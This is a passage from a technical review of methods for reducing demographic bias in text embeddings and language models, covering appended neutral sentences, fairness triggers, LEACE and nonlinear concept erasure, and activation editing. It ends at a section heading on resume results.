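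The same ability explains why stronger models follow explicit statements. "This person is male" contains a word with a clear position along the gender direction, and a good model moves the embedding of the whole text towards it. "Unknown" has no such position, so to use it correctly the model would have to cancel the gender association created by another word. The correction would also have to vary by occupation, since it should be large for a nurse, small for a politician, and in the opposite direction for a miner.

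Uriot did not establish why the errors tend towards the female side. Perhaps texts that mention gender are more often about women, so the word "gender" acts as a weak female cue. If so, a different wording might shift the embeddings differently, but Uriot tested only one debiasing sentence for each kind of stereotype.

### A small retrieval test

Retrieval systems embed a query and return the texts whose embeddings are most similar to it. To see how over-compensation would affect retrieval, Uriot wrote five sentences about senior military officers, each in a female, a male and a neutral version. One, for example, was about commanding a fleet. The collection also included five unrelated sentences, about things like cats and trains. Uriot used the embedding model UAE-Large-V1, one of the three that had handled the gender-unknown sentence best.

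A query for high-ranking army personnel was most similar to the neutral sentences, then the male ones, then the female ones. When the query included a sentence saying that the person's gender was not known, similarity still differed by gender, but the female sentences came first.

How much this matters depends on how many results are kept. With the plain query, the top ten results contained three male and three female sentences, but each male sentence ranked above its female counterpart, and the top seven contained three male sentences and only one female one.

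Uriot dropped the gender-unknown sentence and searched twice instead. The system retrieves the top ten results for a query about a woman, then runs the same query about a man and keeps every result down to the lowest-ranked of those ten. This returned all fifteen relevant sentences and none of the unrelated ones. The test was easy because the unrelated sentences had nothing to do with the army. In a large collection, the same rule could return many irrelevant texts that rank above the lowest of the ten.

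All of these experiments measured similarity and retrieval. Uriot did not train a classifier on the embeddings or measure a demographic gap in decisions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but someone using a newer embedding model can repeat the word-association test in minutes, since it needs only word lists and a few dozen short texts.

### What a fixed sentence does to a linear classifier

A simple model shows what to expect when the embeddings do feed a classifier. It is an idealisation: suppose that appending a fixed sentence adds the same list of numbers, v, to every embedding e. A linear classifier such as logistic regression calculates a score w·e + b and approves anyone above a threshold. With the sentence added, the score becomes

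w·(e + v) + b = (w·e + b) + w·v

The extra term w·v is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change the ranking of applicants or the difference between the groups' average scores. It only shifts the scores relative to the threshold, as if the operator had made the classifier more lenient or more strict.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the classifier approves anyone who scores above 0. The table shows what happens when a fixed sentence raises every score by 1, and when the operator instead appends each person's own group.

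| Added text | Average score, A | Average score, B | Gap in average scores | Approved, A | Approved, B | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Fixed sentence (+1 for everyone) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Own group (−0.2 for A, +0.3 for B) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 62% | 42% | 20 points |
| Own group (+0.3 for A, −0.2 for B) | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 79% | 24% | 55 points |
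| Own group (−0.7 for A, +0.8 for B) | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 42% | 62% | −20 points |

The fixed sentence cuts the approval gap from 38 points to 24 because the classifier now approves most people in both groups. An auditor could easily mistake this for a reduction in bias. A fixed sentence that lowered every score by 1 would produce the same 24-point gap by rejecting most people. If the operator resets the threshold to approve the original number of applicants, the gap returns to 38 points. Refitting the classifier on the modified embeddings also restores the gap, because training can absorb w·v into the constant b.

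In real embeddings, the shift varies from one text to another because the language model processes the appended sentence together with the rest of the text. Some models also average over all the tokens in a text. If an operator appends twelve tokens to a twelve-token text, averaging roughly halves every difference between texts. This would halve the gap in average scores between the groups, but also the gap between qualified and unqualified applicants, so the ranking would stay the same.

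We can use Uriot's two tests to check how far the idealisation of a constant shift holds. If the appended sentence shifted every occupation equally, the correlations would not change, because they depend on the occupations' relative positions, but the word-association scores would, because they depend on which side of neutral each occupation falls.

In the projection test, eleven models had a statistically significant correlation between the gender direction and the human ratings, averaging 0.68. Adding the gender-unknown sentence lowered the correlation in all eleven, to an average of 0.43. In one model it fell from 0.83 to 0.73, which is close to the result of a constant shift, since that would leave the correlation unchanged. In another it fell from 0.61 to 0.02, so the sentence disrupted the stereotyped pattern along that direction.

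Removing the correlation does not guarantee a fair classifier. The gender direction Uriot measured comes from pairs of words like *she* and *he*, but a classifier may still use gender information from other parts of the embedding.

### Telling the classifier each person's group

Appending a sentence that names each person's own group shifts the two groups' embeddings by different vectors, v_A and v_B. The gap in average scores then changes by w·v_A − w·v_B, which can narrow, widen or reverse it, as in the last three rows of the table. The ranking within each group stays the same.

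This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, as Hardt and colleagues' correction does. They calculated the thresholds from measured error rates, but here the size of the adjustment depends on where the embedding model places the words "man" and "woman". Using different cutoffs for different groups also raises a legal problem for American employers.

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tried to train a classifier to use the group label properly. They fed embeddings from earlier language models into a small network with one component that processed every text and an additional component for each group, which the group label switched on. The final decision used the outputs of the shared component and the active group component.

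They tested this on biographies from *Bias in Bios*, with gender as the protected attribute, and on Moji, a set of tweets whose sentiment the classifier had to label as positive or negative. In Moji, the protected attribute is whether a tweet resembles African American English or Standard American English. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups, combined over all classes.

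| Method | Moji: accuracy (%) | Moji: gap (points) | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Biographies: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group label | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Group label | 64.8 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| Balanced training data | 74.0 | 21.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Balanced training data and group label | 74.9 | 13.8 | 79.4 | 9.2 |
| Group label, adjusted after training | 73.5 | 7.1 | 80.5 | 11.1 |

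Adding only the group label more than doubled the gap on Moji. Ordinary training optimizes accuracy on the training data, so if dialect and sentiment are correlated there, the classifier can learn to predict sentiment from the dialect label. Han and colleagues write that the label raised accuracy on both datasets, but in their results accuracy on Moji fell by nearly seven points, evidently because the label predicted sentiment poorly in the test tweets.

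Balancing the training data removed most of the benefit of using the shortcut. Han and colleagues discarded examples until each sentiment or occupation had equal numbers from both groups. After balancing, the label reduced the gap on Moji from 21.5 to 13.8 points and slightly raised accuracy. A larger network without the label did no better than the original one, so the improvement didn't come from the extra size. On the biographies, the label added almost nothing to the improvement from balancing. Balancing also cut the training set from about 257,000 biographies to 37,000 and lowered accuracy by nearly three points.

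The adjustment in the last row changes only how much weight each group's component gets in the classifier trained on unbalanced data with the group label. Han and colleagues chose the weights that gave the smallest gap on separate development data while keeping accuracy above a minimum. On Moji, the classifier became fairer when it received mostly false information about the writer's dialect. The component for the opposite group got 99% of the weight for one group's tweets and 64% for the other's.

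The result is specific to a classifier with a large bias and to a dataset that allowed the researchers to measure it.

### Triggers that supply a false group

A false group signal can be the same for everyone. In *Fairness Reprogramming*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for a short string of words, called a fairness trigger, that they could append to every text to make an already trained classifier fairer. Their text classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, that they had trained to detect toxic posts in Civil Comments.

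They left the classifier unchanged and trained only the trigger. A second network tried to guess which group a comment mentioned from the classifier's output, and the search minimised

classification loss − λ × guessing loss

where λ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. A good trigger keeps the toxicity predictions accurate and makes the guesses about the group as poor as possible. To aim for equalised odds, the researchers also gave the guessing network the true label, so that the trigger had to hide the group among comments that were equally toxic. To aim for demographic parity, they gave it the classifier's output alone.

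The resulting triggers, such as "paul long course parish body", are not meaningful sentences. Another trigger included the words "diocesan" and "proceedings". Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect which religion a text mentioned and ran it on each trigger alone. It assigned the "parish" trigger a 0.98 probability of mentioning Christianity. Appending that trigger to a harmless comment beginning with "muslims" lowered the comment's toxicity score from 0.149 to 0.073.

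Appending the same sentence to every text shifts every score equally in a linear classifier, but it can shift scores by different amounts in a deeper one, which is why this method can reduce bias. Zhang and colleagues assume that the classifier combines two estimates, one from words related to toxicity and one, in the form of a probability, from words that reveal the group. They prove that as the appended sentence, or trigger, becomes an ever more certain sign of one group, the classifier's output stops carrying information about the real group among texts with the same true label.

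Suppose that, judging by their words, one comment has an 80% probability of being about Christians and another has a 20% probability. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Appending a trigger that is 10,000 times more likely to appear in texts about Christians than in other texts multiplies both odds by 10,000, giving 40,000 to 1 and 2,500 to 1. Both probabilities now exceed 99.9%, and the difference between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to less than 0.1, so a classifier that uses these probabilities can no longer distinguish the comments by group.

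However, the trigger only adds the same constant to both comments' log odds, so the gap between them does not change. A linear classifier that used log odds would keep the whole gap, as in the idealised model. The method therefore suits a classifier that processes the trigger and the text together, and there is much less reason to expect it to help a logistic regression fitted to embeddings.

The theorem also assumes that words related to toxicity are separate from words that reveal the group. In real comments they overlap, since a slur is evidence of both. The experiments only partly support the theory. They show that the triggers carry a strong religious signal, but not that this signal fully explains the fairer predictions.

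The triggers gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than further training the classifier on the same data. Five-word triggers were about as effective as longer ones, and triggers still reduced the gaps when the researchers used only 1% of the tuning data. They also worked on a copy of the classifier trained from a different random starting point, so an operator without access to a model's weights might be able to develop a trigger on a substitute.

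Unlike Uriot's sentence, a trigger makes a strong but false claim about the group, which is the kind of statement models handle well. The embedding models in Uriot's test followed a statement that someone was female or male but mishandled a statement that the gender was unknown. The researchers also found the trigger by searching against a fairness measure, so they did not have to guess which words would work.

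A trigger hides the group from one particular classifier but leaves the original cues in the text. Zhang and colleagues note that the method depends on the trigger being absent from the classifier's training data. If an operator later updated the classifier on texts that included the trigger, it could learn to ignore the constant phrase and use the original cues again.

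## Erasing demographic information from embeddings

Concept erasure aims to remove demographic cues from the embedding, whereas fairness triggers leave them in place. The operator fits a transformation on embeddings of people whose group is recorded to remove the group information, then applies it to every new embedding before classification. The language model does not change, so the method also works with embeddings from a commercial service. How well it works depends on the kind of predictor that might be used to recover the group information and on whether the groups have equal base rates.

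### Early methods and their critics

The idea began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a direction g, of length 1, that separates words like *he* from words like *she*. They then subtracted that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as the names of occupations:

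x′ = x − (x · g) g

After its gender component is removed, "nurse" no longer leans towards either end of the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such corrections mostly hide the bias. They tested two debiasing methods and could still recover the gender bias from the distances between supposedly neutral words. Words with the same stereotype, as "nurse" and "receptionist" might be, can stay close together even after both have lost their gender component.

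Other researchers used adversarial training, in which one network produces the embedding, a second predicts the protected attribute from it, and training adjusts the first network until the second fails. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg warned that this failure is weak evidence that the attribute had been removed. A new classifier trained on the finished embeddings could still recover it, because training had only made one particular network fail.

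Much of the later work is aimed only at preventing linear models from predicting the attribute, a narrower goal for which success can be proved. An early method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves this in a single calculation.

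### Linear guardedness and LEACE

An embedding is linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding. A linear score is a weighted sum, so a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. Groups with the same average embedding therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights.

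Many transformations would equalise the averages, including one that sets every embedding to zero. LEACE picks the linear one (plus a constant) that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance:

1. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of all the embeddings, and their covariance with group membership.
2. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). This "whitening" rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
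3. Find the one whitened direction that covaries with group membership, and remove it with a projection P.
4. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening, and add μ back.

In one line,

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

For an attribute with two values, this simplifies. With d for the difference between the two groups' average embeddings,

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

Take a hypothetical embedding of only two numbers. The first is 1 for a qualified applicant and −1 for an unqualified one. The second is 1 for members of group A and −1 for members of group B. The groups are the same size, with base rates of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. The overall mean is then (0, 0), both numbers have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.4, and d = (0.8, 2). Putting these into the formula gives

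r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 0.4x₂, 0)

| | Share of applicants | Original embedding | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 35% | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0) |
| Unqualified, group A | 15% | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, 0) |
| Qualified, group B | 15% | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0) |
| Unqualified, group B | 35% | (−1, −1) | (−0.6, 0) |
| Average of group A | | (0.4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Average of group B | | (−0.4, −1) | (0, 0) |

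LEACE deletes the second number, which directly encodes the group. It also subtracts 0.4 from the first number for everyone in A and adds 0.4 for everyone in B. Without that adjustment, the embedding would not be guarded, because a linear predictor could guess "A" for every qualified applicant and be right 70% of the time. Subtracting only the obvious group direction, as the early word-embedding methods did, would still allow this prediction.

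The guarantee has two limits, even for linear predictors. First, it covers only average loss. A logistic regression fitted to predict the group from the erased embeddings would give everyone the same score, but a threshold chosen by hand can still reveal some people's group. In the last column, for example, everyone above 1 belongs to B. Second, the guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, the group averages differ slightly because the eraser was fitted to a sample.

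If the operator knows each person's group when the decision is made, an even smaller edit is enough. Belrose and colleagues derive a version of LEACE that subtracts from each embedding the part that group membership predicts. In the example, it gives the same result as ordinary LEACE because the group can be determined exactly from the second number.

### Why overall and within-label erasure conflict

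The two groups now have equal averages, but LEACE has over-compensated in favour of B among equally qualified applicants. Qualified applicants from A and B originally had the same first number. Now those from A have 0.6 and those from B have 1.4, and the same gap of 0.8 separates the unqualified applicants.

This follows from the different base rates, just as the repaired lender's unequal approval rates did. Suppose a linear score treats the groups alike among people with the same true label, with an average of m1 for qualified applicants and m0 for unqualified ones. The group averages are then 0.7 × m1 + 0.3 × m0 in A and 0.3 × m1 + 0.7 × m0 in B. With β for the difference in base rates, here 0.4,

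overall difference = β × (m1 − m0)

In the original example, the first number gives m1 − m0 = 2, so the overall difference between groups is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This is the gap that LEACE moved into the comparison between groups with the same label. The overall difference is zero only if β is zero or m1 equals m0. If m1 equals m0, the score no longer separates qualified from unqualified applicants on average, so the linear task signal is gone.

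He, Li and colleagues proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) that when a two-valued task label and a two-valued attribute are associated, no transformation can equalise the two attribute groups' average embeddings both overall and within each label while keeping a linear task signal. The proof makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so it applies to text embeddings as well as to the images they studied. They also proved a parallel result for nonlinear methods. If an embedding is made completely independent of the attribute but still carries information about the task, it must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same label.

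They also built an eraser for the other goal, which removes the group difference within each label but leaves the difference that comes from the base rates. In the example, it turns every qualified applicant into (1, 0.4) and every unqualified one into (−1, −0.4), regardless of group. A linear predictor can again use qualification to guess the group, but it can't use anything else in the embedding.

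The choice between the two corresponds to a choice between fairness measures. Overall erasure equalises the groups' average scores, as demographic parity equalises their approval rates. Within-label erasure equalises average scores among the qualified and among the unqualified, which is the counterpart of equalised odds. The correspondence holds for average scores only, and actual decisions depend on where the threshold lies. After LEACE, these are the approval rates in the example:

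| Approve everyone scoring above | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 70% | 100% |
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |

A perfectly guarded embedding can therefore produce a demographic parity gap of 40 points in favour of A or 30 points in favour of B, so an operator who wants equal approval rates still has to measure them.

### What overall erasure does to the task

In the example, a threshold of 0 still separates qualified from unqualified applicants without error. Real scores scatter, however, so the distances between applicants matter. LEACE shrinks the gap between a qualified member of A and an unqualified member of B from 2 units to 1.2, and widens the gap between a qualified member of B and an unqualified member of A to 2.8. If scores scatter normally with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a random qualified member of A outscores a random unqualified member of B drops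 from 92% to 80%. The chance for the opposite pairing rises to 98%, but such pairs are much rarer, so the ranking is less accurate overall.

He and colleagues, who were interested in privacy, measured this loss with image embeddings. In their scenario, a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two are strongly associated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77.

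The table gives the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attackers in the last two rows are given the diagnosis and predict whether the tube is present.

| | Original | LEACE | Within-label erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
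| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of the linear and neural attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance far more than within-label erasure did, although the two methods hid the tube about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between images with and without a tube, as the theory predicts. After LEACE, the linear classifier was worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients who had already received a tube.

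Among patients with the same diagnosis, subtracting the average difference from each embedding according to the patient's recorded tube status raised the neural attacker's score by 0.066 to 0.142 above its score on the original embeddings. Part of the average difference came from the diagnosis, and subtracting that part from patients who already shared a diagnosis created a new difference between them. The same thing happened to the qualified applicants in the worked example.

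When the association is weak, the choice of eraser matters much less. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, within-label erasure prevented about two-thirds of this cross-group loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Within-label erasure also needs more data, because both the task label and the attribute must be known for everyone in the fitting sample, and each combination must include enough people. Only about 100 of the X-rays available for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung. A company with few women among its qualified engineers would have the same problem.

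### Keeping the task signal on purpose

LEACE uses no task labels, so it can remove useful information by accident. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, an extension of LEACE that removes the embeddings' covariance with the attribute while keeping their covariance with the task label exactly the same.

This does not always help. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two erasers remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either. In the worked example, SPLINCE divides the four erased scores by 0.84, which restores the original average gap between qualified and unqualified applicants. But the scores keep the same order and relative distances as after LEACE, so the refitted classifier makes the same predictions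 by rescaling its weight. Members of B still score higher than equally qualified members of A.

The choice matters when the operator uses regularisation or keeps the old classifier. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case on a version of *Bias in Bios* where the task was to distinguish professors from everyone else. They varied the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, then tested on data without that correlation. As the correlation became stronger, SPLINCE kept more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and for the group with the most errors.

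To test the second case, they applied the erasers to the last layer of Llama models without retraining, aiming to remove occupational stereotypes but keep gender where it is part of a word's meaning, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, both erasers removed most of the influence of stereotypes on whether the model continued with "he" or "she". LEACE lowered the odds ratio for the influence of factual gender from 15.7 to 12.1. SPLINCE raised it to 24.3, so the model's behaviour changed even though the covariance was preserved.

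### Why nonlinear predictors can still recover the attribute

Two groups can have the same average even when their members have different values. In the worked example, the members of A are at −1.4 and 0.6 after LEACE, and the members of B are at −0.6 and 1.4. No linear rule fitted to these points does better than a constant guess, but a small neural network can learn a rule with several cut-offs that identifies every member's group correctly.

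This also happens in practice. On the face images, He and colleagues trained attackers on embeddings from which LEACE had erased demographic information, then tested them on people whose images had not been used to fit LEACE. Depending on the embedding model, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, close to guessing, while neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

Most embedding-based classifiers use a linear predictor, such as logistic regression, so linear guardedness covers them. If the operator later replaces the linear predictor with a neural network, the guarantee no longer applies.

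One way to extend linear erasure is to calculate many nonlinear features of the embedding and erase the attribute linearly from those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects the attribute only from predictors that are linear in the new features. A predictor that combines the features nonlinearly may still find it. To stop every predictor, the embeddings must have the same distribution in each group. No known formula achieves that in one step, so nonlinear methods learn a transformation through training.

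### Nonlinear erasers compared

Three recent methods search in different ways.

LEOPARD (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*) also uses a linear transformation but removes many more directions than LEACE. It learns a projection onto a smaller space in which the groups' distributions match as closely as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more. The best version runs LEACE first, because LEOPARD matches the distributions only approximately and can leave the groups' averages slightly different.

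Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, passes the embeddings through a series of small neural networks. Each network is trained to reduce its output's statistical dependence on the attribute, using a measure that is zero only when the two are independent. The training also keeps the output dependent on the original embedding and, if available, the task labels. Between rounds, a separate calculation makes the useful information more prominent so that the next network is less likely to discard it.

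The newest of the three, which Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October 2026, uses an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the original embedding from the code and the person's group. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the code and the group

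The decoder receives the demographic group separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it, but the code must contain everything else for the reconstruction to be good. After training, which uses no task labels, the operator discards the decoder and gives the code to the classifier.

All three have results on *Bias in Bios* with embeddings from BERT. One neural network predicts the person's gender from the erased embeddings, and another predicts which of 28 occupations the person has. Always guessing the most common answer would score about 54% for gender and roughly a third for occupation. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods.

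| Method | Gender guessed correctly (%) | Occupation predicted correctly (%) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
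| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56 | about 56 | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56 | about 61 | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 | Simai and colleagues |

SPLINCE is missing because its *Bias in Bios* test had two classes instead of 28. The figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable either. Simai and colleagues attacked the embeddings with a larger neural network, restarted it three times and kept its best result, so 56% is harder to achieve in their test than in Saillenfest and Lemberger's. They also ran the rival method themselves and reported the best of five training runs for each method.

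Even so, the autoencoder's lead is large. It lost about 6 points of occupation accuracy, while Obliviator lost about 19 with occupation labels and about 24 without them. Three other kinds of attacker recovered gender from its codes between 54.3% and 56.8% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of one attacker. The codes still contain some demographic information, however. On tweets, a statistical test for any dependence between the code and the writer's dialect never found one in samples of 1,000 but found one in at least half of the samples of 5,000.

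The embedding model also affects how much erasing gender reduces task accuracy. With embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder kept occupation accuracy at 76% with gender recovery at about 57%. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, given task labels, made gender unrecoverable from DeepSeek embeddings with only a small loss of accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender with occupation and is not necessarily a fact about the world.

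Better models can reduce the loss of useful information from erasure, but they can't remove the conflict between erasure and usefulness that He and colleagues proved. If most nurses in the data are women, an embedding that identified every nurse would also let an attacker guess gender better than chance, so complete erasure must remove some information about occupation, whichever model produced the embedding. The autoencoder's theoretical guarantee of perfect erasure likewise assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues tested this assumption with artificial data in which one of three useful quantities was increasingly tied to the group. The erasure still worked and the two independent quantities survived, but the tied one gradually disappeared.

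Hiding gender also did not result in men and women being treated equally. Saillenfest and Lemberger calculated the root mean square, across occupations, of the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. DP here is the sum, over all 28 occupations, of the difference between the rates at which men and women are assigned to each one.

| | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap in true positive rates | DP |
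|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.5 | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions kept | 72.7 | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions kept | 70.1 | 0.106 | 0.40 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 0.082 | 0.29 |

With 50 dimensions, the attacker was barely better than guessing, but about half of each disparity remained. The remaining difference in assignment rates shows that the embeddings still contained some gender information, since a classifier using embeddings independent of gender would assign occupations to men and women at equal rates. Even independence would not guarantee equal true positive rates, however. Part of the improvement may also come from the loss of accuracy, because a classifier that misses most members of an occupation leaves less room for a gap between the true positive rates for men and women.

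The moderate settings look more useful. With 250 dimensions, the classifier lost about 9 points of accuracy, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13. The remaining errors no longer followed the usual pattern of missing women in male-dominated occupations and men in female-dominated ones.

### Erasing without attribute labels

Every method so far needs embeddings labelled with the protected attribute, which many organisations may not collect or have never collected. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. Its data come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can write a short profile. The classifier predicts from the text of a question and answer whether readers rated the answer as helpful, and its prediction should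 not depend on who wrote the answer.

The researchers embedded both the answer and its writer's profile, then calculated which directions in the answer embeddings vary with the profile embeddings. Removing the 50 strongest directions should remove traces of the writer's background, whatever they are, so a single removal covers country, gender and reputation. For comparison, they also applied the standard version of the method, which finds the directions from attribute labels and removes far fewer of them.

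The gap in the table is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates. For two groups, this equals the difference between their rates. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over embeddings from BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| | Gap, no erasure | Gap, erased with labels | Gap, erased with profiles | Accuracy, no erasure | Accuracy, erased with profiles |
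|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3 | 57.8 |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Stack Overflow, gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 | 54.3 |

On the technical sites, profiles reduced the country gap more than labels did. Removing 50 random directions changed little, so the improvement did not come from removing directions arbitrarily. However, the profile method removed many more directions than the label method, which makes the comparison between them uneven. Profiles barely reduced the country gap on the English-language site or the gender gap on Super User, and on Stack Overflow they widened a gender gap that had been close to zero.

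The accuracy losses are larger than they look, because half of the answers in each test set were helpful and guessing would score 50%. On the mathematics site, erasure cut the classifier's advantage over guessing by about a third, from 11.0 points to 7.1. Profiles mention degrees and jobs as well as places, and the method can't separate a writer's expertise, which may well show in an answer and make it more helpful, from where the writer lives.

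It also relies on the profile and the text revealing the attribute in similar ways. Shao and colleagues prove that strong, well-aligned correlations between text and profile, and between profile and attribute, imply a correlation between text and attribute, and they give counterexamples where the implication fails. An operator cannot tell which case applies without some labelled data. Shao and colleagues had to infer users' gender from first names and country from a free-text location field to check whether the gaps had closed.

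## Editing demographic directions inside the model

A prompt-based classifier produces its Yes or No answer after dozens of layers, and demographic information can affect the answer at any of them. The operator has no finished embedding to correct, so activation editing changes the model's internal values while it runs, to try to keep race or gender neutral throughout the calculation.

For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a list of numbers called an activation, which every layer updates. Part of each update comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. In a hiring prompt, information about the name at the top of the resume may spread to hundreds of other tokens by the last token, where the model computes the probabilities of Yes and No. If an operator corrected only the last token's activation at one layer, later layers could copy the information in again. To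 prevent this, Karvonen and Marks edited every token's activation at every layer in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested the edit on the realistic hiring prompts in which anti-bias instructions had failed.

### Affine concept editing, step by step

Their method, affine concept editing, relies on the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction in their activations. To neutralise race, the operator does the following at each layer:

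1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the activations of each group over all tokens. This gives two averages, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a very wide range do not dominate. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
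4. When the model processes a real application, shift every activation along u until it reaches b.

In one line, for an activation v,

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u, where b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2

For gender, the operator finds a second direction the same way and subtracts both corrections. The texts in step 1 came from the synthetic decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, so the operator doesn't need labelled resumes or records of past hiring decisions.

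In a hypothetical example, an activation has only two numbers, both with the same standard deviation. The average activation is (13, 14) for white people and (7, 6) for Black people. The difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8).

| | Activation | Position along u | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, white people | (13, 14) | 19 | |
| Average, Black people | (7, 6) | 9 | |
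| One token of a resume, unedited | (10, 15) | 18 | |
| The same token, moved to the midpoint | (7.6, 11.8) | 14 | 4 |
| The same token, set to zero along u | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 18 |

The edit moves the token's activation along u from near the white average to halfway between the groups. Anything the activation encodes at right angles to u stays the same.

In this example, both groups end up with the same average, (10, 10), as LEACE would guarantee, but only because the two numbers vary equally. If the second number had twice the standard deviation of the first, step 2 would tilt the direction, and about a third of the difference between the averages would remain after the edit. Affine concept editing therefore isn't guaranteed to stop a linear predictor from recovering race, and the argument for using it depends on how it affects the model's decisions.

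### Why zero is not neutral

A simpler edit sets the component along u to zero. In preliminary tests, this worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations are part of the cause.

The table shows why the size of an edit could matter. Both groups have values far from zero along u, so zeroing moves the token 18 units, to a value that would be unusual for a person of either race. Later layers then receive activations unlike any in training. Moving the token to the midpoint shifts it only 4 units and keeps it within the normal range.

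### Results on real resumes

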